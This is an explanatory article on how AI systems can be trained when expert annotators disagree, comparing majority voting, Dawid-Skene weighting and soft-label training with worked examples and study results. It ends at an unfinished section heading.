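# Training AI on Expert Disagreement: Distributions, Individual Views and Majority Answers

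## What is lost when expert answers become one label

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a computer model learns from examples that people have already answered. A doctor marks a scan as healthy or not, or a reader marks a comment as abusive or not, and the model adjusts until it gives similar answers on new cases. The people who supply the answers are called annotators, and they may be specialists or paid members of the public. Any annotator can make a mistake, so developers often ask several about the same example. When the answers differ, developers usually use majority voting, which keeps the most common answer and discards the rest (Xu and Jurgens, *Beyond Consensus*, 2026).

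Majority voting makes sense if one answer is right and the others are mistakes, which is close enough to true for many tasks. It works badly when the annotators are economists judging whether a government should raise the minimum wage. Competent economists disagree about that after careful thought, and nothing that happens later will show which of them was right. An AI system that gives policy advice has to learn from such people, and what it can learn depends on how much of their answers the developers kept.

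### From answers to labels

In an invented example, forty economists judge the proposition "The government should raise the minimum wage by 10 percent." Twenty agree, eight are uncertain and twelve disagree. A hard label attaches a single answer to the question, in this case "agree". A soft label is a probability distribution over the possible answers, here (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), the shares who agreed, were uncertain and disagreed.

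The choice matters because of how training works. A classifier, which is a model that sorts inputs into categories, gives a probability for every category. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, point out the oddity that follows: the model's output is a distribution, yet developers usually train it against a single answer. During training a program compares the model's probabilities with the label, computes a penalty called the loss, and nudges the model's internal numbers so that the loss falls. The usual loss is the cross-entropy,

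H(p, q) = −Σ pₖ log qₖ

where pₖ is the weight that the label puts on answer k and qₖ is the model's probability for that answer.

The hard label puts all the weight on "agree", so the loss approaches zero only as the model's probability for "agree" approaches 1. With the soft label, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the economists' shares. Suppose one model predicts (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and another predicts (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). Under the hard label, the first model's loss is 0.02 and the second's is 0.69. Under the soft label, the first model's loss is 2.31 and the second's is 1.03, so the second model now does better. A model trained on hard labels may still spread its probability across several answers to a question it has not seen, but that spread reflects uncertainty about which answer would win the vote rather than an estimate of how experts are split.

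Majority voting discards expert disagreement, but training on one answer at a time can preserve it. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) proves that a developer can draw one annotator's answer at random on each pass through the data, train on it as a hard label, and get the same expected loss as with the soft label. If 30 percent of annotators answer "disagree" and are outvoted, random drawing still uses "disagree" as the label in about 30 percent of many passes, while majority voting never uses it.

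The lowest loss that any model can reach on the example's soft label, 1.03, is the entropy of the distribution, −Σ pₖ log pₖ, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Entropy is zero when everybody gives the same answer and greatest when the answers split evenly, which for three answers means about 1.10 nats. The forty economists' answers are therefore at 94 percent of the maximum. Researchers who study economists use this ratio to decide what counts as agreement. Geide-Stevenson and La Parra Perez (2021), in *Consensus among economists 2020*, collected answers from 1,436 members of the American Economic Association, with "agree", "agree with proviso" and "disagree" as the options, and treated a ratio of 0.80 or less as consensus. Under this rule, a split of 70, 15 and 15 percent counts as consensus, with a ratio of 0.75, but a split of 65, 20 and 15 percent narrowly misses, at 0.81.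 The invented panel is far from consensus at 0.94, although its hard label is "agree".

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, also produce probabilities. Given some text, a model assigns one to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) describes the standard way to put a survey question to a model. The researcher writes out the question with lettered options, ends the prompt with "Answer:", reads off the probabilities of the tokens "A", "B" and "C", and rescales them to sum to one. If the three letters get 0.30, 0.06 and 0.24, and other tokens share the remaining 0.40, the model's answer distribution is (0.5, 0.1, 0.4). Like a soft label, this is a probability distribution over the possible answers, so a researcher can measure how much the two differ, for instance with KL divergence, which is zero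 when they are equal.

### What each label leaves out

The hard label for the invented panel is "agree", although it fell just short of a majority, with exactly half of the forty economists choosing it. The label would be the same if all forty agreed, or if fourteen agreed, thirteen were uncertain and thirteen disagreed. Entropy is zero in the first of these cases and almost at its maximum in the second.

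The discarded answers may be the better ones. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) separates two meanings of "bias" that developers tend to confuse. An annotator whose answer lies far from the average is statistically biased if the average is taken as the truth, but may simply know more about the case than the others do. If the twelve who disagree included every economist on the panel who has studied low-wage labour markets, the vote would have discarded the specialists' answers.

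A soft label restores the split but still leaves out information. It would be (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) whether the twelve dissenters were the specialists or a random dozen, because counting answers removes the names. Counting also discards how sure each person was. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) distinguishes soft labels made by counting annotators' single answers from those made by asking each annotator for probabilities. On a yes-or-no question, twenty people certain of "yes" and twenty certain of "no" produce (0.5, 0.5), as do forty people who each think the two answers equally likely. In the first case, an official should ask what the two camps know or want, whereas the second suggests that nobody in the group knows the answer.

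Replacing the soft label with its entropy loses even more information. A panel split evenly between "agree" and "uncertain" has the same entropy, 0.69 nats, as one split evenly between "agree" and "disagree", though only the second panel has experts with opposite views.

The largest omission is the experts' reasons. The Kent Clark Center polls a panel of economists on policy questions, and its *David Autor* page lists the labour economist's votes and comments. Autor voted "uncertain" on whether ending enforcement of a US anti-bribery law would raise American firms' long-term profits, commenting that he knew of no evidence. He gave the same answer on whether reclassifying marijuana would raise social welfare, because everything depended on the accompanying rules, and on a question about the motives for foreign aid, because he did not understand it. A tally counts all three as the same answer,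 but the first calls for more research, the second for a more specific proposal and the third for a better question. Autor also agreed that tariffs on Chinese electric cars would raise employment in the US car industry, but added that the cost per job would be very high. A model trained only on the vote could easily mistake it for an endorsement of the tariffs.

Experts also differ in how confident they are. The Kent Clark Center asked its panel whether matching other countries' trade barriers would substantially reduce the US trade deficit. Autor disagreed with a confidence of 6, while another member answered "uncertain" with a confidence of 2.

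### Why policy questions are different

Plank (2022), in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, grants that a single correct label makes sense for questions on which people agree, such as whether an image contains a bird or what the capital of Italy is. She objects to using one for questions with several plausible answers, such as whether a comment is toxic. Even so, Fleisig and colleagues cite work in which annotators disagreed over whether a picture of a bird counts as a "bird", though a clearer instruction can settle that dispute. Computer code is even easier to judge, at least when someone has specified what the program should do, because a developer can run it against tests.

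Both remedies are hard to apply to the minimum-wage proposition because it combines three questions. The first is a forecasting question about what will happen to employment and pay over the next few years. The second is a causal question about how much of any change will come from the higher minimum wage. The third is a value judgment about how to weigh higher pay for most low-wage workers against lost work for some. An economist who ticks "agree" gives a single response to all three, so readers can't tell how the economist answered each one.

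Two hypothetical panels of forty economists could both split 20, 8 and 12 for different reasons. On the first, everyone expects the same small loss of jobs, but they disagree about whether the gain in pay is worth it. On the second, everyone cares about the same things, but they disagree about how many jobs will be lost. A convincing new study of employment might bring the second panel together, but it would not resolve the first panel's dispute, because its members already agree on the facts.

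Real economists appear to divide in both ways. For *Why Do Economists Disagree About Policy?*, Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba (1997) surveyed specialists in labour and public economics at 40 leading US universities and received 134 replies. Respondents rated their support for policy proposals from 0 to 100, estimated the relevant economic effects, and answered general questions about their values on redistribution, efficiency and individual responsibility. At least three-quarters of respondents took the same side on only one of the 13 proposals, a higher petrol tax. Support for a typical proposal varied about as much as if the answers had been spread evenly across the scale. Policy positions were more closely related to respondents' values than to their numerical estimates. The median labour economist expected a 10 percent rise in the minimum wage to cut teenage employment by 1 percent, and labour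 economists were on average close to neutral on raising it.

The result conflicts with Milton Friedman's 1953 view that most policy disputes come from different predictions. But the three economists acknowledge in a footnote that their values questions could also be described as asking about general policy preferences, and people who favour redistribution in general are likely to favour particular redistributive policies. The survey is therefore better evidence that differing estimates explain little of the disagreement than that moral values explain the rest.

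Even the causal part of the question can't be settled by the kind of test that settles a dispute about code. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, defines the effect of a treatment t, compared with an alternative c, on a unit u as Yₜ(u) − Y꜀(u), which is the outcome with the treatment minus the outcome the same unit would have had with the alternative. Nobody can observe both outcomes. If a country raises its minimum wage this year, for example, the outcome without the rise is a counterfactual that never occurs. Holland calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference and describes two ways round it. Researchers can assume that conditions stay stable enough to compare a unit with itself at another time, or they can estimate an average effect by comparing many units. Both approaches rest on assumptions that no one can test directly. They also work better for classrooms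 than for national economies, because there are few national economies and many shocks hit them at once. Autor raised this difficulty about the cancellation of US foreign aid programmes, which he expected to harm growth in the recipient countries, though he thought no research design could measure the harm.

Experts can also disagree when they analyze the same data. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, gave 73 research teams the same survey data and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The estimates ranged from large negative effects to large positive ones, and the teams' choices of method explained very little of the range. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, replied that the teams had tested several hypotheses, since the data included more than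 one measure of immigration and six measures of policy support, on matters from pensions to housing. If so, part of the spread came from a vague question. Policy propositions are often at least as vague, so expert answers to them could vary for the same reason.

Gordon and Dahl, in *Views among Economists*, found broad consensus on a panel's answers to many economic questions, especially where there was a large body of existing research. Rittel and Webber (1973) therefore went too far, for the factual parts of social problems, when they concluded in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning* that policies for such problems "cannot be meaningfully correct or false". Experts can also agree on value judgments. Geide-Stevenson and La Parra Perez report strong consensus among US economists that incomes should be more equal. But that consensus is not a factual finding, and economists have no special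 authority over how much equality a country should want. A label that merges the factual answer with the value judgment makes the value judgment seem to be supported by the evidence.

### What to train on and what to tell the user

Researchers have answered the problem in four ways, each with its own methods:

- Infer one best answer, by treating the forty economists as imperfect witnesses to it and giving more weight to the reliable ones.
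- Keep the distribution, and train the model to predict that half of the panel agrees.
- Keep each person's answers, and train the model to predict how each economist would vote.
- Choose a panel, by deciding openly whose predicted votes should count on this question and combining those.

These proposals are about what a model should learn to predict. People often confuse this with what it should tell a user, which is a separate decision. A model that has learned the distribution (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) can recommend the rise in the minimum wage because "agree" is the most common answer. It can also report the split, or explain the main positions and leave the choice to the user. Researchers have classified some of these forms of answer as different kinds of pluralism. A model trained to find one best answer can also present the case against that answer.

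A model's answers can follow a very different distribution from the one it describes. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose among three options with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent. Over 200 calls, it chose the most likely option 98 percent of the time. They also tested it on 100 questions from US opinion surveys, without giving it target probabilities, and measured the error on a scale from 0, where two distributions match, to 1, where they do not overlap. Asking the model to play 100 survey respondents one by one gave an error of 0.46, while asking it to describe how the public had answered gave 0.22. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, asked three models to predict the opinions of particular groups. On 37 percent of questions from the World Values Survey, the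 top answer in the distribution that a model wrote out differed from the answer to which it assigned the highest token probability.

So a developer could train a model on all forty answers, confirm that it can state the split accurately, and still release an adviser that tells nearly every user "agree". Testing may not catch this problem. Fleisig and colleagues observe that models built to capture many views usually still give a single output, and that researchers have had no good way to judge that output except by how closely it matches the majority label.

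## The case for inferring one best answer

If one of three doctors misses a fracture on a scan, the fracture is still there. A model trained to predict that a third of doctors see nothing would learn to reproduce the mistake. People who want to infer one best answer think most expert disagreement comes from errors like this. They treat each expert's answer as an imperfect measurement of something real, and look for the combination of answers that comes closest to the truth.

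Some evidence supports inferring one best answer. Xu and Jurgens cite research by Abercrombie and colleagues in which annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25 percent of the time across four language tasks. If people often contradict themselves, at least some of the disagreement between annotators must be noise.

### Majority voting and the jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the classic mathematical defence of majority voting in 1785. His theorem, as set out in *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021), concerns a choice between two answers, one of which is correct. It assumes that all voters have the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under those assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises as the group grows and approaches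 1.

Suppose eleven voters are each right 60 percent of the time. The majority is right whenever at least six of them are, so its chance of being right is

Σ C(11, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.75, summing from k = 6 to k = 11,

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of eleven. The *Supplement to Jury Theorems* gives figures for larger groups. With seventeen such voters the majority passes 80 percent, but voters who are right only 51 percent of the time need a group of 1,771 to get that far. The arithmetic also works in reverse. If each of the eleven is right 40 percent of the time, the majority is right only 25 percent of the time.

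Economists on a panel usually have more than two options. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe an extension by List and Goodin that covers this case. Each economist only has to be more likely to pick the correct answer than any particular wrong one. If every economist picks the right answer with probability 0.4 and each of two wrong answers with probability 0.3, the most common answer in a very large group will almost certainly be correct, even though each economist is wrong more often than right.

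Real panels break the independence assumption. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that even when a secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, their votes can still have common causes, such as shared evidence, concepts and methods. Economists who judge a minimum-wage proposal have learned from similar textbooks and read many of the same studies. If an influential study is misleading, many of them will be wrong together, and adding more economists who trust it will not cancel the error. In a more realistic version of the theorem, the majority still becomes more accurate as the panel grows, but the shared evidence limits how accurate it can get. If that evidence supports the right answer on seven questions in ten and misleads on the rest, no panel, however large, will be right more than 70 percent of the time.

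Statisticians express the loss as an effective number of independent votes,

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of voters and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of just 0.1, forty economists are worth about eight independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth only ten. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived similar limits for experts who give numerical estimates and described them as remarkably low. The experts need not have talked to each other for this to happen. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, modelled the correlation between judges and found that a central factor was how strongly the pieces of information they rely on correlate with each other.

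Researchers have measured how much correlated errors weaken panels of language models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and took the majority answer of 100 people as correct. Over 1,000 items, the average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Their majority answer was right 72 percent of the time, but would have been right about 94 percent of the time if their errors had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten open-weight models, which were equivalent to 3.5 independent votes.

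People did better in Kohli's data, where ten human answers were worth four to six independent ones. That figure is rough because Kohli treated the annotators as interchangeable and the answer key was itself a human majority. Nobody can run the same calculation for economists on most policy questions, because it requires knowing which of their answers were wrong.

### Weighting the witnesses

Majority voting also gives a careless expert the same weight as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a way to distinguish the two without knowing the correct answers. They were addressing the errors medical staff make when compiling patient records, where nobody can look up the true entry.

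The model assumes that every item has a true label, which nobody sees, and that every annotator has a confusion matrix, a table that gives the probability of each possible answer for each true label. The table can describe a bias as well as an overall error rate. For example, a doctor might call 98 percent of sick patients sick, but also 30 percent of healthy ones. A "sick" answer from this doctor raises the odds of sickness by a factor of about 3, while a "healthy" answer raises the odds of health by a factor of 35.

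*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains that the model assumes annotators' behavior stays the same throughout and their errors are independent given the true label. The probability of each candidate label is then proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability of each of the annotators' answers given that label.

Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand, and three experts with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 vote "yes", "no" and "no". If the truth is "yes", the first expert is right and the other two are wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If the truth is "no", the same votes have probability 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability of "yes" is therefore 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8, so "yes" is the best answer even though two of the three experts voted "no".

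Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into a weighted vote, as *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) shows for the general model. In the two-answer case, an expert with accuracy a gets a weight of log(a / (1 − a)), which is 2.20 for an accuracy of 0.9 and 0.41 for 0.6. The best expert in the example can therefore outvote five weaker ones but not six.

In practice nobody knows the accuracies at the start. If developers knew the true labels, they could work out the error tables by counting, and if they knew the tables, they could work out the labels as above. Dawid and Skene estimate both by alternating:

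1. Start with provisional labels, for instance from a majority vote.
2. Compare each annotator's answers with the current labels and fill in that annotator's error table.
3. Use the tables to recalculate the probability of each label on every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 2 counts correct answers and errors in fractions. If an item is "yes" with probability 0.8, a "yes" answer counts as 0.8 of a correct answer and 0.2 of an error. An annotator who usually agrees with the eventual consensus gets a high estimated accuracy, and their answer can then decide a question on which the others split.

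Dawid and Skene called the procedure slow but sure. According to *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021), nobody at the time understood when it would converge or whether the data were enough to determine the error tables, but later researchers proved that related methods can recover them. The original procedure is still in use. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied it to labels from two language models. When only two annotators disagree, their votes cannot show which is right, and the study used 400 human-labelled examples to set its starting error tables.

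Better weighting does not correct errors that annotators share, though. Kohli ran the Dawid and Skene procedure on the nine language models and got 70.7 percent accuracy, slightly worse than the simple majority. On another of the four datasets, it did better than the majority but closed only about a tenth of the gap to independent voting. The procedure treats agreement as a sign of competence, so when annotators make the same mistakes, it can give them the most weight.

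### Hard questions and divided groups

The original model has another weakness, which *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) notes: it takes no account of how hard an item is. An expert who gets an obscure question wrong loses as much credit as one who gets an easy question wrong. *Truth Inference at Scale* (2019) describes later models that estimate difficulty along with the true answers and the annotators' ability. In a common version for yes-or-no questions, the probability that an annotator is right is

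1 / (1 + e^(−ability × ease))

An expert with an ability of 2 is right 88 percent of the time on a question with an ease of 1, and 55 percent of the time on a question with an ease of 0.1. Even good experts are close to guessing on the second question, so a wrong answer there barely lowers the estimate of their ability.

A model of this type would probably classify the minimum-wage proposition as very hard rather than rate twelve of forty economists as incompetent. But it would still assume that a correct answer exists and that the experts had trouble finding it. Xu and Jurgens describe the whole family of models as assuming that each item has a single hidden label and that disagreement is noise around it.

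*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) relaxes that assumption by giving each subgroup of annotators its own true answer. In this model, an annotator either gives the subgroup's answer or answers carelessly, and the model estimates how often each person is careless. It keeps an unusual answer as the subgroup's view if most members give it, but treats it as noise if only one member does.

They tested this on simulated data, where they knew the truth. They created 150 annotators, split 80 to 20 between a majority and a minority, and varied how often the two groups held different opinions. The correlation between estimated and true reliability was 0.81 for NUTMEG and 0.58 for MACE, an earlier model that infers one answer for everyone. Systematic disagreement between the groups had lowered MACE's reliability estimates for good annotators. NUTMEG's advantage may be smaller on real data, because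 the simulations assumed, as NUTMEG does, that each group has one answer, and they included extreme cases in which the groups disagreed on everything.

The results on real ratings were mixed. Ivey and colleagues divided annotators by gender, age, race and education, and trained classifiers to predict each group's ratings. For politeness, labels from NUTMEG produced better predictions than majority labels or the raw answers. For offensiveness, the choice of labels made no significant difference, which they attribute to a lack of systematic differences between the groups.

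Identifying a small group's view also takes a lot of data. In the simulations, five answers per item were enough to recover a minority's view with 92 percent accuracy when the minority made up 30 percent of the annotators. At 10 percent, it would have taken more than fifteen. Expert panels are often small, and a school of thought with two members on a panel of forty would be hard to distinguish from two careless people. The developer also has to decide which groups matter. For economists, dividing the panel by gender, specialism or views on redistribution could give three different sets of "true" answers.

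### Discussing until everyone agrees

Adjudication uses discussion instead of arithmetic to choose a label. Annotators who disagree meet and explain their answers until they settle on one. This can work very well when someone has overlooked something. If only one economist noticed that a proposal exempts small firms, a short discussion will help more than any weighting scheme.

Dietrich and Spiekermann explain that discussion usually helps because members share sources that the others lack, which gives everybody a broader basis for judgment. Sharing also makes their judgments less independent, since they rely on the same sources. Discussion sometimes makes judgments worse, because misleading evidence spreads, members copy those who spoke earlier, or the group follows a bad leader.

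Someone training a model cannot tell from the final label which of these happened. Suppose twelve economists start out seven to five in favour of a proposal, and after an hour of discussion all twelve sign "agree". The five may have found a mistake in their reasoning, deferred to a famous colleague, or accepted a vaguer wording that each side interprets in its own way. If the dataset stores only the outcome, it will show twelve votes for "agree" in every case, and a Dawid and Skene model would count them as twelve independent confirmations.

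Keeping the pre-discussion votes and each member's reason for switching would preserve most of the information that adjudication hides. The extra work is small compared with the time of twelve economists.

### Where the approach fails on policy

All these methods work best when a question has a correct answer, such as "Will teenage employment be lower next year?" or "Does this bill exempt small firms?" If economists disagree about either, some of them are wrong, and it is sensible to train on a weighted combination of their answers.

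Suppose ten economists answer 100 yes-or-no policy questions. They all agree on 60. On the other 40 they split six to four, always into the same two groups, because four of them care more about the incomes of the poorest. Nobody has made a mistake. A developer fits a Dawid and Skene model with one accuracy per economist, starting from the majority answers. The estimated accuracy is 100 percent for each of the six and 60 percent for each of the four, and repeating the steps doesn't change these estimates. Even if the developer caps accuracy at 99 percent, the answer of any one of the six outweighs those of all four dissenters combined on any new question.

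If the procedure started from the four dissenters' answers, it would settle on the opposite result, which is just as stable: the four are always right and the six are right 60 percent of the time. The first solution fits the data better only because it makes four people unreliable instead of six. The outcome therefore depends on a headcount, as in a majority vote, but looks like a measurement of competence. This is worse than an ordinary vote, which at least doesn't reduce the dissenters' weight on the next question.

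Developers may not notice the problem. Kapania and colleagues, cited by Fleisig and colleagues, found that machine learning practitioners could not distinguish minority opinions from noise. Some tests can separate error from dissent, but they need more information than a table of votes. NUTMEG would recover both camps' answers in this example if the developer already knew who belonged to which camp.

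Defenders of the approach reasonably reply that many policy disputes are partly factual. Dietrich and Spiekermann add that political questions are often difficult because they are ambiguous, not because they have no correct answer. One remedy is for the group to vote on the premises and derive the conclusion from the results.

Voting on the premises of an argument can give the opposite result to voting on its conclusion. Suppose each of forty economists will support a minimum-wage rise if and only if they accept two premises: that it would eliminate few jobs, and that a rise eliminating few jobs is worth having. Fourteen accept both, thirteen accept only the first and thirteen accept only the second. Each premise passes by 27 votes to 13, so voting on the premises favours the rise, but a direct vote rejects it by 26 to 14. According to Dietrich and Spiekermann, which procedure is more likely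 to be right depends on what the voters are competent to judge. Economists are better placed to judge the first premise than the second, which suggests inferring one best answer on the first and leaving the second to whoever is responsible for the decision. An official may still want a single recommendation, but it should not rest on an estimate of which economists have the correct values.

Splitting the question will not settle every dispute, because differing estimates explained little of the disagreement that Fuchs and colleagues found among economists. Experts' accuracy on the factual part can also be hard to test. Developers can check forecasts of next year's employment against the outcome and weight experts accordingly, but they can't check estimates of how many jobs a past minimum-wage rise destroyed, because the answer depends on what would have happened without the rise. For such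 questions, the estimated accuracies rest on agreement among the economists, many of whom have read the same studies.

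## Training on the full distribution of answers

A developer who doubts that the forty economists' answers are evidence of a single right answer can instead train the model to predict how the economists split. Singh and colleagues defend a strong version of this idea. They argue that when competent people persistently disagree, the distribution of their answers is the correct training target, not a noisy estimate of something else. By that standard, a model that gives "agree" a probability of 0.98 gets the minimum-wage question wrong, even though "agree" was the most common answer.

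### The soft-label loss

With the economists' shares as p and the model's probabilities as q, adding and subtracting Σ pₖ log pₖ splits the cross-entropy loss into two parts:

H(p, q) = −Σ pₖ log pₖ + Σ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The loss is the entropy of the economists' answers plus the KL divergence. The entropy is 1.03 nats whatever the model predicts, so lowering the loss always means lowering the KL divergence.

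Take a model that predicts (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) when the economists split (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). Its KL divergence is

0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.05) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.05) ≈ −0.294 + 0.277 + 0.538 ≈ 0.52 nats.

Most of the penalty comes from the "disagree" answer, which 30 percent of the panel gave and to which the model assigned a probability near zero. The penalty for a prediction of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) is only 0.03 nats.

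The loss also determines how each training step changes the model. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh give the gradient, which implies that a step pushes the model's score for each answer up or down in proportion to pₖ − qₖ. For the prediction (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), the soft label pushes "agree" down by 0.4 and "disagree" up by 0.25, while the hard label pushes "agree" up by 0.1.

KL divergence is not symmetric. KL(p‖q) weights each answer by the share of economists who gave it, so it heavily penalizes a model that puts almost no probability on a common answer. KL(q‖p) weights each answer by the model's own probability, so it penalizes the model little for ignoring an answer. If the model predicts (1, 0, 0) for the economists, KL(p‖q) is infinite and KL(q‖p) is only 0.69.

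Both versions are zero when the model matches the shares exactly, so Singh and colleagues go too far when they write that the reverse version, KL(q‖p), is lowest when the model puts everything on one answer. The collapse happens when a model can't match the shares. Suppose 100 economists split 49, 2 and 49, and a crude model can predict only (0.9, 0.08, 0.02) or equal thirds. KL(p‖q) is 1.24 for the first prediction and 0.32 for the second, so training with it would lead the model to predict equal thirds, which covers both camps. KL(q‖p) is lower for the first prediction, at 0.59 against 0.68, even though that prediction gives one of the large camps only 2%. No real model matches every panel perfectly, which is a good reason to train with KL(p‖q), the version that penalizes omissions.

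### What soft labels improve

This research relies mainly on two datasets because they have unusually many answers per item. ChaosNLI (Nie and colleagues, 2020) has 100 answers for each of 3,113 sentence pairs. People judged whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it or does neither, a task called natural language inference. CIFAR-10H (Peterson and colleagues, 2019) has about 50 answers for each of 10,000 small photographs, which people sorted into ten categories such as "cat" and "ship".

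Singh and colleagues compared hard and soft labels on both datasets and on POPQUORN, a set of 3,700 texts, each rated for politeness by about seven people. People agree about most of the CIFAR-10H photographs, so the researchers used 1,103 chosen to include many contested ones. An existing model turned each text or photograph into a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers kept that model frozen and trained only a small classifier on top of it, so that differences in the results would come from the labels. They tuned the hard-label and soft-label classifiers separately, then trained each ten times from different random seeds.

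| Dataset | KL divergence, hard → soft | Accuracy, hard → soft | Entropy correlation, hard → soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 0.367 → 0.319 | 51.8% → 55.3% | 0.13 → 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10H, contested subset | 0.596 → 0.406 | 78.5% → 78.1% | 0.35 → 0.49 |
| POPQUORN | 0.430 → 0.361 | 52.0% → 52.0% | 0.33 → 0.41 |

Soft labels brought predictions closer to the annotators' answers on all three datasets. KL divergence fell by 32 percent on CIFAR-10H and by 13 and 16 percent on the other two. The average fall is therefore about 20 percent, not the 32 percent that Singh and colleagues report. Learning the minority's answers did not make the classifiers worse at predicting the majority's. Accuracy, measured against the majority answer, rose on ChaosNLI and did not change significantly on the other two datasets.

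The entropy correlation measures how closely the model's uncertainty rises and falls with human disagreement across items, with 1 as the maximum. Soft labels raised it by 61 percent on average, but from a low base. On ChaosNLI, the classifier's uncertainty accounts for only about 8 percent of the variation in how much people disagreed (the square of the correlation). A model with that correlation, used as an adviser, would often present a settled question as contested or a contested one as settled.

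Using a better model can evidently matter more than the choice between soft and hard labels. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained a whole language model, rather than a small classifier, on ChaosNLI and got an entropy correlation of 0.64 with soft labels and 0.49 with hard ones. Even the hard-label model tracked disagreement better than Singh and colleagues' soft-label classifier, though it had already learned the task from other large datasets.

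Kohli also tested whether real disagreement data were needed. Label smoothing is a free alternative that takes a fixed share of the probability from the majority answer and spreads it evenly over all the options. With a share of 0.3 and three options, the label becomes (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) on every question where the majority answer is "agree". If this worked as well as soft labels, paying 100 annotators would be unnecessary.

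Smoothing improved KL divergence, which fell from 0.226 with hard labels to 0.175 at the best setting, compared with 0.136 for soft labels. But at all five settings Kohli tried, the entropy correlation stayed between 0.45 and 0.49, no better than with hard labels. Smoothing treats every question as equally contested, so the model can't learn which ones are more contested. The heaviest smoothing beat soft labels on the most contested third of items, but its error on the clearest third was more than twice as large. To check that the soft-label model had not just learned the habits of particular annotators, Kohli trained it on 80 of the 100 annotators and tested it against the other 20. Its correlation was still higher, at 0.58 compared with 0.42 for smoothing.

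Other comparisons also support soft labels. *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 training methods on six datasets. The best results came from soft labels and from an equally simple method that keeps every annotator's answer as a separate training label. Both beat more elaborate methods that trained directly on the evaluation metrics.

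Some of the gain in such studies could come from collecting new answers, which also corrects mistakes in the old labels. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) separates this effect from that of soft labels by comparing training on the original labels, a new majority vote and new soft labels. On a set of ambiguous images, soft labels gave 4.0 to 7.1 percentage points higher accuracy than the new majority vote. The gain was smaller on images that were easier to read.

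### How many experts a soft label needs

Few developers can afford 100 economists per question. Kohli drew smaller groups from ChaosNLI's annotators, trained on their answers, and measured how much of the full improvement over hard labels remained. Training on three annotators per item kept 81 percent of the improvement in KL divergence, but only 51 percent of the improvement in entropy correlation. The figures were 91 and 74 percent with ten annotators, and 94 and 89 percent with twenty. The two percentages became equal at about fifty annotators.

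KL divergence improves quickly because it depends mostly on the size of the largest group, which can be estimated from a few answers. Entropy also depends on the smaller groups. If 30 percent of a profession disagrees with a proposal, a random sample of three members will include no dissenters 34 percent of the time, making the question look more settled than it is. With ten members, this happens 3 percent of the time.

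Kohli found a similar gap on conversations that people had rated as safe or unsafe, but expects the exact numbers to differ between tasks. On this evidence, a panel of forty economists is large enough to show how the profession splits and which questions split it most. The number of questions is a bigger problem, because Kohli trained on 2,179 items and a panel that voted on one question a week would take about 42 years to produce that many. Kohli did not test how to divide a fixed budget between more questions and more answers per question.

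A developer whose training software accepts only one label per item can still use all the answers. The developer can draw labels at random from the answers, or use a method that Gheibi and Ghazizadeh call multipass, which goes through the actual votes in shuffled order, one per pass through the data. Over forty passes, multipass would label the minimum-wage question "agree" twenty times, "uncertain" eight times and "disagree" twelve times.

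On CIFAR-10H, a model trained on randomly drawn labels had a cross-entropy of 0.505 against the annotators' full distribution. The soft-label model scored 0.510, a difference chance could easily explain, and the majority-vote model scored 0.728. Multipass did about as well as random drawing. The labels have to change often, though. When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh drew new labels only every 50 passes, the loss rose to 0.669, most of the way to the majority-vote result. Giving each photograph another photograph's answers reduced accuracy to 12 percent, close to guessing, so varied labels alone do not explain the benefit.

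With only 5 to 50 votes kept per photograph, both methods beat soft labels at every number of votes. But with five training runs per setting, none of these differences is statistically reliable after correction for the number of comparisons. The results also all come from one dataset and one type of model. For now, the choice between soft labels and changing hard labels is mainly a matter of convenience.

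### Judges and dermatologists
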